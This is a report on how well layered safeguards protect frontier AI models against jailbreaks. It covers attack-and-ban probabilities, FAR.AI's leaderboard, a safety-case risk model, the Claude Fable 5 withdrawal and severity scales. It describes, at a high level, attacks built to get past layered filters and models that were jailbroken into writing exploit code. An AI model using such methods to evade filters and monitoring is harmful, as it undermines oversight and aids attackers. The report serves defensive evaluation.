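A filter gives limited protection if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose each try has a 5% chance of success. The chance that 20 tries all fail is 0.95^20, about 36%, so the attacker has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. After 100 tries, that chance is over 99%. If a better filter halves the chance per try to 2.5%, the attacker still has a 40% chance of succeeding within 20 tries and a 92% chance within 100.

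Detection can limit the number of tries. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that people who get round its safeguards may lose access. Suppose each failed try also carries a 10% chance that the developer bans the attacker for good. Call the attacker's chance of ever succeeding P. The first try succeeds 5% of the time. It fails 95% of the time, and after 90% of those failures the attacker still has an account and is back where he started, with the same chance P. Therefore

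P = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.90 × P

which gives

P = 0.05 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.90)

or about 34%. Without the bans, a patient attacker would be practically certain to succeed in the end. With them, he loses his account first about two times in three, however patient he is.

Improving either control now helps. If the filter halves the chance of success per try to 2.5%, P falls to 20%. If the chance of a ban doubles to 20% instead, P falls to 21%. Filters that stop more attempts also give the monitoring system more failures to detect, so money spent on prevention makes detection more useful.

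The 34% chance is for a single success, but a serious project needs many answers. Suppose the attacker finds a universal jailbreak and needs ten answers, with a 10% chance of a ban after each of the first nine. His chance of getting all ten is 0.9^9, or about 39%. His overall chance is then 39% of 34%, or about 13%.

That is probably too favourable to the developer, because successful attacks are harder to detect than failed ones. A blocked request is clearly logged, while an attack that got past the classifier may look like ordinary traffic. If the system that searches the logs resembles the classifier, it may miss the same attack.

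Bans also affect innocent people. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests, a customer who makes 1,000 such requests a year can expect about five false alarms. If each carried a 10% chance of a permanent ban, she would have about a 40% chance of losing her account within the year. A developer therefore has to base bans on patterns in the log instead of banning people at random after single blocks.

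### When a banned user comes back

The 34% assumes that a ban is permanent. If the attacker can open another account, he gets another 34% chance:

| Accounts the attacker can open | Chance of ever succeeding (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 3 | 72% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 99% |

With unlimited accounts, the attacker is certain to succeed eventually and needs 2.9 accounts on average, so the bans only add to his costs. If an account costs $5, they add about $10 to the price of a jailbreak. If each new account requires a stolen identity that costs $1,000, he will spend about $2,900 on average, which would put off many fraudsters but not a well-funded group.

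The developer can also try to recognise people who return. If it keeps out half of the banned attackers each time they try to come back, an attacker's chance of ever succeeding is about 51%. If it keeps out nine in ten, the chance is about 37%, almost as low as with permanent bans. Reviews that cover several accounts, like those OpenAI describes, therefore help its bans work.

A banned user can also switch to another model, so even under a permanent ban he may lose only the difference in ability between that developer's model and the next best one he can get.

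### An attack designed for layers

In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), a team mainly from FAR.AI working with AISI researchers, reported tests of a layered system. Conventional attacks never got past it on clearly dangerous questions, but an attack designed for layers succeeded in 71% of cases. The conventional attacks' zero success rate therefore reflected their own weakness as much as the strength of the defence, because none of them had seriously tested how the layers worked together.

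The 71% can't be applied directly to commercial products. The test system consisted of fairly small open-weight models, and its filters lacked the extensive training that Anthropic gives its classifiers, so a commercial system may have better filters. But McKenzie and colleagues also favoured the defenders by setting the filters to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which would make most products unusable.

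They advise developers not to reveal which layer blocked a request. Refusals should look the same and take the same time, whether they come from a filter or from the model itself. One way to do this is to run every request through all the stages, even after one has flagged it. Developers should also keep their filter models, and close relatives of those models, private and train them on private data so that they differ from anything an attacker can study. They should also test the complete system against attacks designed to get past several layers, since good results for each layer don't guarantee a good result for the whole.

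Some of this advice has drawbacks. A developer that sends everything through every stage loses the compute savings that Anthropic got from its lightweight first check. Honest users also learn less from uniform refusals about what went wrong. A developer can still say plainly that it has refused a request without saying which component made the decision. This avoids the secretly weakened answers that people objected to in Claude Fable 5.

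McKenzie and colleagues still call defence in depth "a sound principle". Their simple filters stopped all the conventional attacks on the most dangerous questions, and most attackers use conventional methods or weaker ones. Even the attack designed to defeat layered defences succeeded less often against the layered system than the best conventional attack did against the model alone. It succeeded in 71% of cases, while a version without information about which layer had blocked it succeeded in 33%. The comparison is rough because the two versions also differed in other ways, but it suggests that hiding this information is worthwhile even if doing so has some drawbacks.

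## Measuring how much protection the layers give

A developer can say how much time or money a particular attacker would need to get past its safeguards, though it can't claim that they stop every jailbreak. For example, it might say that someone with $1,000 and no special training would need more than a week to get useful help with a cyberattack.

Testers report how much protection the layers give in dollars, in hours of expert work, or as the share of attacks that succeed. A model can look strong on one measure and weak on another.

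### The FAR.AI leaderboard

In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI published a comparison of the safeguards on four leading models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The testers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from publications, code repositories and online forums, and adapted them because developers often block the exact wording of well-known attacks (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the testers ran 1,000 random combinations and another 500 picked by an experienced red-teamer.

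They tried these on harmful requests in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each domain had 72 requests. Half were technical questions that outside specialists had reviewed, and half were simpler questions with an obviously harmful purpose.

Running every combination on every request would have taken too many resources, so the testers dropped weak combinations early. A combination had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least 12 of 24 new ones. The testers called it universal if it then succeeded on at least 54 of the full set of 72 requests (75%).

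| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-picked combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Someone who knows what usually works hardly needs to search for a universal combination. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones, even though the expert had not tailored them to any model or domain.

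Automated graders decided which answers counted as harmful. People checked 600 of these decisions and agreed with 89%. The graders wrongly counted about 2% of the failed attacks as successes but missed about 24% of the real successes, so the true totals for Grok and Gemini are probably higher.

The weaknesses differed by domain. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that an attack costing $58 obtained harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. The technical results don't support this if "attack" means a universal jailbreak, since they include none for biology on that model.

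### Putting a price on a jailbreak

The $58 is the cost of testing Grok 4.5 divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The testers spent about $3,700 and found 63. A real attacker needs only one and can stop there, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for someone who tests one combination at a time. This attacker tries each combination on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. If it survives, the attacker extends the test to about 100 requests to make sure that it works reliably. The estimate is then roughly

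price per request × requests per combination × combinations tried before one works

Timm and colleagues raise the estimate when the successful combinations closely resemble each other, because ten versions of one idea give an attacker fewer separate chances than ten different ideas.

This method gives a cost of $206 for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, while the announcement gives $24. An attacker who skips the quick check and tests every combination in full would pay $954. The estimated cost therefore varies about fortyfold with the method of calculation. The models ranked in the same order under every setting Timm and colleagues used, so the ranking is more reliable than the prices.

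Dividing by the number of jailbreaks found is impossible when that number is zero. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Timm and colleagues used a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If a share p of all combinations worked, the chance that 1,000 random ones would all fail is (1 − p)^1000. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/1000

If more than three combinations in 1,000 worked, the test would very probably have found at least one. An attacker searching at random should therefore expect to test at least 333 combinations, which would cost at least about $14,200.

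This bound depends on how much testing FAR.AI did. The figure for biological weapons on Grok 4.5 is also $14,200, as it is for every domain on Fable 5, because the testers found nothing in those cases either. If they had tested 10,000 combinations and still found nothing, the bound would have been about ten times as high without any change to the models. The bound therefore can't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

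It also bounds only the average cost, so a lucky attacker could succeed on the first try. It applies only to someone who has FAR.AI's tools and searches at random through the same collection of techniques, and a different method may cost much less.

### What passing a minimum test shows

FAR.AI published the leaderboard with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires models to have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that prevent known or easily found jailbreaks of these kinds from working reliably. Other developers already use the necessary defences, so a model that fails has weaknesses that its maker could have fixed.

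A model that passes has resisted the attacks in the test, which are not the most powerful ones. The announcement calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". FAR.AI's Adam Gleave has said that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies because running them at this scale would have cost too much.

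Results from a minimum test and a hard one can differ widely, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks in which the model looked for software flaws and wrote code to exploit them. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

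AISI had advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks. It could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the model that checks for unsafe content, and it saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider would have to guess this from refusals, which might take much longer. FAR.AI also tested the model after its public release on 9 July, and by then OpenAI had responded to AISI's findings. The two results are therefore compatible, but a buyer who saw only the leaderboard would have had too favourable an impression of GPT-5.6 Sol.

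FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the Minimal Standard when they buy AI systems. That would be a good way to exclude the worst-protected models, but it wouldn't reliably identify which models are safe enough for dangerous capabilities, partly because developers can prepare for a published test. FAR.AI plans to keep adding attacks, which should make such preparation less useful.

### Success rates per attempt

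Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests, measures how often a single attempt succeeds. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives these results for three models it reported on in November 2026:

| Model | Attempts that obtained help with chemical weapons | Attempts that obtained help with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
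| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Such rates are useful for comparing models that face the same attacks, but they don't show how likely a particular person is to succeed. In Gray Swan's contest that month, participants sent 5.7 million messages and 2.8% of them worked. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of working, someone who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once.

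Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded, although the average participant sent more than 1,200 messages. Many of those who failed probably gave up early. The successful participants averaged 133 successes each, which suggests that they found something that worked and reused it. The 2.8% success rate therefore combines a small group who found the models easy to break with a large group who never succeeded.

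In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used an AI model to attack Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and later added Fable 5.1. The attacking model tried two methods on each of 7,826 harmful requests, on subjects from malware to insults and copyright infringement. One method adapts to the target's replies, while the other rewords the request just once. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judging models, each from a different company, found the answer harmful.

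| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, all attempts | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Success rate if all five judges must agree | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91% | 56% | 76% |
| Success rate among replies, adaptive method | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Success rate among replies, single rewording | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Across all attempts, Fable 5 was about twice as hard to break as Opus 4.8. Much of the difference came from how often Fable 5 gave no reply. When it did reply to the adaptive method, it gave harmful answers almost as often as Opus 4.8. The missing replies still count as protection, because they give an attacker nothing. But a test made up only of harmful requests can't measure how many people with harmless requests would also get no reply.

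The newest model, Fable 5.1, did worst. Franco used a newer attacking model against it, which may explain part of the increase, so Franco trusts the direction of the change more than its size. The result is still a good reason to test each new version separately rather than assume it is at least as safe as the last.

Fable 5 gave 426 harmful answers in this comparison, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. These results are compatible because a model can give harmful answers to one request in 37 without any single technique working on three quarters of the requests in a domain. Franco also included many milder harms, and on cybersecurity requests only 0.28% of the attempts against Fable 5 succeeded. These rates also can't be compared with those from Gray Swan's contest, which counted every message as an attempt, because one of Franco's adaptive attempts could include many messages.

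### Hours of expert work

AISI measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that they have found one in every system they tested, but that the search is taking longer for some models and subjects. For biological misuse, they needed 40 times as long for one model as for another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

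Most of the improvement is in the few subjects that developers guard most closely. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the head of AISI's red team said that jailbreaks for heavily guarded biology requests took about five hours, while those for other harmful requests took about ten minutes. The latest model from one company might take 30 minutes to break, and the latest from another five hours.

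AISI's newest figures are for cyberattacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) also gives about six hours for OpenAI's newest ChatGPT at the time, probably in the same test. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's system card says only that AISI often needed hours.

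The six-hour figure is for professionals and excludes the years they spent learning and the tools they already had. A beginner might need months or never succeed, but one with money might hire an expert. At a hypothetical rate of $300 an hour, six hours would cost $1,800, far less than FAR.AI's $14,200 for a random search. A measurement of effort is therefore informative only if it is reported with who is making the effort and what help they have.

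### From effort to risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could use such measurements to estimate risk. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the example, the developer argues that the expected harm from misuse of its AI assistant will stay below a chosen limit. The attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

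Specialists first write a set of requests that such an attacker would need answered. Red-teamers then try to get the answers, and the developer records how many answers each has obtained after a given amount of work. Each answer scores from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). The red-teamers should be more skilled than the novices, have at least the same resources, and earn large bonuses for success. They should not own shares in the developer, since they could profit from a favourable result. The developer lets them keep working when they would have been banned, and adds the time they would have lost to a ban.

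The second part of the method estimates how many attackers would put in that much work. In simplified form, the yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts in a year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers try before giving up, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who has spent time t. The integral gives the average chance of success across all attackers.

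Safeguards lower the risk by slowing attackers down. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and can use five a day, which takes 20 days with an unprotected model. If getting past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the attacker finishes on day 60, and someone who would have given up on day 30 never finishes. The developer calculates the risk with the protected model and subtracts the risk if it had not released the model. The difference is the model's uplift, the extra harm the model is responsible for.

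How much protection safeguards give depends partly on how long people will keep trying to get past them. Suppose 1,000 people a year want to use a chatbot for fraud. Of these, 200 would spend an hour looking for a jailbreak, but only 20 would spend 40 hours. If a jailbreak takes an hour to find, 200 people get through. If better safeguards raise the time to 40 hours, only 20 do.

If one in 20 of those who get through commits a fraud that costs its victims $100,000, better safeguards reduce the expected loss from $1 million a year to $100,000. They are then worth up to $900,000 a year to society. But if half of these frauds would have succeeded without a chatbot, the safeguards prevent only half as much loss and are worth at most $450,000 a year.

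When layers raise the time a jailbreak takes from one hour to forty, the reduction in risk depends on how many people give up in between. If everyone willing to spend one hour would also spend 100, the extra time stops nobody. A developer that reports only the number of hours therefore hasn't shown how much protection the layers give.

Safeguards can also get weaker after release, because many more people start looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers to keep working throughout a model's life, and the developer to respond within a month if the estimated risk is about to exceed the limit. They simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. The simulated attackers needed time to turn the model's answers into a weapon, so the risk took three months to pass the limit and a response within a month was fast enough.

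The paper presents the numbers in its simulation only as an illustration and describes the whole model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs. The model is also unsuited to harms that an attacker can do quickly or with few answers. If the attacker needs only two days, a developer that takes a month to respond will be too late. The method is still useful because the developer has to write down its assumptions, and critics can then change the doubtful ones and see how much the result changes.

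### Persistent attackers and shared recipes

How long attackers would persist is probably the least certain input. Criminals don't answer surveys about it, so Clymer and colleagues would rely on specialists' judgement. If 100 of the 1,000 would-be fraudsters would spend 40 hours rather than 20, the safeguards would halve the number who get through instead of cutting it tenfold.

The most persistent attackers may also do the most damage. Suppose the 180 people who give up would each have caused $10,000 of harm, and the 20 who persist each cause $1 million. Total harm falls from $21.8 million to $20 million, so a 90% drop in successful jailbreaks reduces harm by only 8%.

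Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can repair weapons, design explosives and plan attacks. Such an organisation is unlikely to give up after an hour, and its members don't each have to discover a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues' example covers lone novices, so a developer would need a separate estimate for groups like this.

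Their model also treats attempts as independent, although one person's discovery can help everyone else. In the fraud example, suppose each of the 20 persistent people has a 5% chance of publishing a working jailbreak. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The other 180 can then copy it in minutes. If the developer does nothing, the expected number who get through is

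0.36 × 20 + 0.64 × 200 ≈ 135

The fortyfold increase in effort now prevents only about a third of the successful jailbreaks. If the developer finds the published jailbreak and blocks it within a month, and attackers arrive evenly through the year, only about 15 of the 180 can use it, and the expected total falls to about 30. When jailbreaks spread, fixing them quickly can matter as much as making them hard to find. Clymer and colleagues' imaginary developer pays for reports, buys jailbreaks on black markets when a novice could afford them, and updates its models every day.

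### Useful answers and weaker models

An attacker who gets past the safeguards may still get poor answers, as Cunningham and colleagues found with Claude Opus 4. Timm and colleagues required answers to be detailed and relevant but did not check whether they were correct, so some of their universal jailbreaks may have produced instructions that would fail. If a jailbreak makes the answers half as useful, counting successful attacks may greatly overstate the risk.

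Developers can no longer count on a jailbreak to reduce a model's ability. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which that loss disappears as models become more capable, and OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 fit that pattern. OpenAI used more than 700,000 chip-hours to search for universal jailbreaks automatically, then tried the best one on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With blocking on, the attack at first succeeded on 10% of the tasks. After OpenAI's repairs it succeeded on none, though that result applies only to this one attack. AISI's jailbreaks of the same model also appeared to leave its hacking ability intact.

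Attackers can also switch models. FAR.AI argues in its announcement that someone refused by one model will probably try others, so society's protection depends heavily on the weakest capable model. In the fraud example, suppose one chatbot takes 40 hours to break and an equally good rival takes one hour. All 200 people willing to spend an hour can use the rival, so the stronger safeguards prevent no fraud.

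The stronger safeguards do help if the rival is less capable. Suppose the rival's help leads to a fraud in one case out of 40, compared with one in 20 for the better model. The 20 persistent people break the better model and commit one fraud on average, while the other 180 use the rival and commit 4.5. The total is 5.5 frauds instead of 10, so the safeguards prevent nearly half.

Attackers' choice of models also creates a problem for safety cases that count only uplift, meaning the risk a developer's model adds to what would exist without it. That baseline includes the help attackers can get from competitors' models, so a badly protected competitor makes the developer's own contribution look smaller. Two companies with equally weak safeguards could each point to the other's model and report almost no uplift, while attackers got help from both.

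## Judging how serious a jailbreak is: the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

A developer that knows how hard its safeguards are to break still has to decide how to respond when someone breaks them. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was. Customers lost access to the model for almost three weeks. Afterwards, Anthropic and its partners drafted a scale for grading jailbreaks so that developers and governments could discuss them in the same terms.

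### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June, together with Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version for partners in Project Glasswing. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. Researchers at Amazon nevertheless found a prompting method that made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

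After learning of Amazon's report, the government applied export controls to both models on Friday 12 June. Such controls normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. This order barred every foreign national from using the models, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone the same day. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client summary, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the American use of export controls and tells developers to consider whether they now need their own way to check users' nationality.

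Two weeks of negotiation followed. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected American organisations. In a letter to the company quoted in *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the talks had yielded "significant progress" and that Anthropic was committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a stricter classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says the answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

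### How much the jailbreak unlocked

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company described the work as routine and defensive. In its view, the technique had only entered the classifiers' safety margin, which covers requests that are probably harmless. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by then.

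Most of this rests on Anthropic's own account, though the dates and the scope of the order do not. The company ran the comparison with weaker models, judged the work to be routine, measured the 99% figure and reported that government testers found the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

The argument depends mostly on the comparison with weaker models, and Anthropic did not say how it was done. Finding a flaw in a large program is much harder than recognising it in a page of code that somebody has already picked out. The result is strong evidence if the weaker models got the whole program and the same prompt as Fable 5, but much weaker evidence if they got only the relevant page. The test also covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and someone who kept using the same technique might have obtained more.

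The exploit code is also hard to explain as part of a safety margin. In the list of categories it published in July, Anthropic classed writing exploits as a high-risk use that it intends to block, rather than a harmless one that it blocks as a precaution. The safeguards therefore let through something of a kind they were meant to stop. Anthropic may still well be right about the harm, because Haiku 4.5 can also write the demonstration, which makes it of little use to a criminal.

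David Sacks, the administration's public voice in the dispute, believed that the jailbreak seriously exposed a model with strong hacking abilities and that Anthropic had declined to fix the problem. His worry was reasonable given Anthropic's own description of its product. The company says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards added, and within three days of its release the government had a report that researchers had got past them. Officials could not know from that report whether the next attempt would go further.

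Anthropic's published timeline does little to confirm or refute the charge that the company had declined to act. In it, Anthropic describes making the repair with the government after the order and does not mention any earlier request. If Anthropic did decline, that would have been normal for a flaw it considered minor, since software companies often leave minor flaws for the next scheduled update. Whether declining was also sensible depends on how severe the jailbreak was, and the two sides had no agreed way to judge that.

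### What the order cost defenders

In an open letter, security professionals including Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, and Katie Moussouris wrote that the order hurt defenders. Withdrawing a model stops every jailbreak of it, which no classifier can do, but it also prevents people from using the model to find and repair flaws.

Nationality was a poor guide to who was dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, the order would have let an American criminal keep access while shutting out a Dutch hospital's security team. The inclusion of Mythos 5 is even harder to explain by the jailbreak, because Glasswing partners already had that model with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted and didn't need to jailbreak Fable 5. The order makes more sense if officials had decided that foreigners should not have the underlying model at all, but in that case the jailbreak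 prompted the order and was not the main reason for it.

Whether withdrawing the model was worth the cost depended on how likely it was that attackers could extend Amazon's technique to get the model's full abilities, which nobody knew in June. Suppose, for illustration, that three weeks without the model would cost its users and the people they protect $100 million, and that attackers with its full abilities would do $500 million of damage in that time. Withdrawal is then worthwhile if the chance of attackers getting those abilities is above 20%. If someone thinks the chance is 2%, the expected loss avoided is only $10 million, but at 40% it is $200 million.

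Anthropic also had a less disruptive option, which was to divert all security questions to a weaker model during the repair, as it already did with almost all biology questions. Users would have lost Fable 5's help with security work but kept it for everything else, and the jailbreak would have unlocked much less.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic drew up its proposal with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and in July it published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, so if the multiple is five, a critical jailbreak is 125 times as serious as a low one.

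Whoever grades a jailbreak scores it on four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Results at the level of an expert, or a large saving of experts' time | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and types of attack | It works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | One prompt works on the first or second try | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries |
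| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Capability gain and ease of weaponisation concern different skills of the attacker. Capability gain concerns hacking skill, and a jailbreak scores high if it helps even experienced hackers. Ease of weaponisation concerns skill with language models, and Anthropic scores it assuming the attacker already knows the technique. A jailbreak can score high on either measure and low on the other. For example, one that only a prompting specialist can operate may still produce excellent exploits.

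Unreliable answers lower the capability gain. Suppose a jailbroken model lists 200 suspected flaws in a program, of which 10 are real. An expert who needs an hour to check each one spends 20 hours per real flaw, which may still be worth the time. A novice can't tell which flaws are real, so gains very little.

The grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Adding may look crude, since a jailbreak that is both powerful and easy to use seems worse than the sum of the two. But Anthropic calls the levels "logarithmic in spirit", and on a logarithmic scale addition does the work of multiplication. If the real danger R is the product of gain G, breadth B, ease E and availability D, then

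log R = log G + log B + log E + log D

so scores that stand for logarithms should indeed be added. The formula breaks down when one of the factors is zero, because a product with a zero in it is zero but a sum is not. Take a famous prompt that works first time on every subject and yields only what a free scanner would find. It would collect points on three axes for a technique that helps nobody. Anthropic deals with this by a special rule: if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

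The other axes have no such rule, which could cause trouble with discoverability. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps to herself scores zero on that axis, which holds the total down. If she later posts it online, the level rises immediately, although the model has not changed. A developer that put off the repair because the level was moderate would then have to rush it. A developer can also keep a jailbreak's score down by keeping researchers quiet, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave have already complained about how much silence the bug bounties require.

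Graders may raise the level that comes out of the sum if they think the sum understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has produced a single result so dangerous that it alone calls for a response, the jailbreak can't be fixed in the near term, or it becomes much worse when combined with another jailbreak that is still open.

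Anthropic plans to use the levels to decide how fast to respond. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. This is an odd example for a warning system, because the damage has already begun. Under the scoring arithmetic, a jailbreak can also reach level 4 before anyone has used it, which is presumably when a developer would most like to know about it.

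The scale covers only computer attacks and would need changes before anyone used it for biological weapons. A fraud technique that only three people know about does limited harm, so it makes sense for secrecy to lower its score. But if three people knew a technique for making a pathogen, one of them could be enough to cause severe harm.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021 and let attackers run commands on other people's servers. The flaw was in Log4j, a free logging component that a vast number of programs used.

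If a language model had existed that December, and someone had jailbroken it and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been very large, because the attacker would have had a way into much of the internet that defenders did not know about. If a jailbroken model did the same thing today, the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell and descriptions of it are all over the internet.

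The 2021 case also shows why graders are allowed to raise a level. Suppose the jailbreak worked only on this flaw, and only the person who found the jailbreak knew the technique. Breadth and discoverability would both score zero, and the total might be only a middling level for one of the worst software flaws of the decade. A grader could raise the level because the flaw is new, critical and in widely used software.

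A score of zero today means only that the jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers already have. Log4Shell is still dangerous to organisations that never installed the patch.

The same steps apply to Fable 5's jailbreak. If Anthropic's tests were sound, weaker models could do everything that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do. In that case the capability gain was zero, and the government withdrew the world's strongest hacking model from defenders over a jailbreak rated CJS-0. If the technique could have got more out of Fable 5 than weaker models can do, the gain was above zero and the other axes would have counted too. The scale would have narrowed the argument in June to whether there was a gain, though it would not have settled it. People could have tested that by giving the technique to skilled outsiders for a week and comparing their results with what the other models could do.

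A drawback of comparing with other models is that grades go out of date. When another company releases a stronger model, the gain from every existing jailbreak shrinks, even if nobody has fixed anything. For example, a jailbreak of Mythos Preview graded in April would have needed a new grade after the weights of GLM-5.3 became public, because that model was nearly as good at writing exploits.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

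On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's own safety body, had also proposed a rating system for jailbreaks, modelled on the one the software industry uses for ordinary flaws. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponisation in Anthropic's draft.

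In July the scale was Anthropic's own draft, published days after the company had lost an argument over a jailbreak of its model. Anthropic's competitors are more likely to use a rating from the Forum. But *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole's (2026) testimony to Congress as the Forum's director, describes the Forum as an industry-supported organisation, so the developers who will receive the grades also pay for the body that defines them.

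0din, a company that buys jailbreaks from researchers, also scores how serious they are. 0din's *Jailbreak Evaluation* starts from the "blast radius", the range of models a technique affects. Anthropic's breadth axis instead counts the tasks a technique works on, and a technique doesn't score higher for also working on competitors' models. This makes sense for a company deciding what to fix in its own product, but a government would also want to know whether the technique works on other companies' models.

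### What two decades of CVSS suggest

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that when a security problem will never be fully solved, organisations need a standard way to describe severity so they can decide what to deal with first. It says the software industry took two decades to learn this, and AI developers are learning it in months.

The software industry's standard for rating security flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), dates from 2005 and scores each flaw from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the basic score for an ordinary flaw adds a number for impact to a number for how easy the flaw is to exploit. A flaw that lets any stranger on the internet read all of a system's data, without changing anything, gets 3.6 for impact and 3.9 for exploitability, a total of 7.5. If the attacker needs an administrator's account first, exploitability falls to 1.2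 and the total to 4.9 (CVSS rounds up). Anyone who knows the facts about a flaw can calculate its score in a few minutes, which is much of the reason the system caught on.

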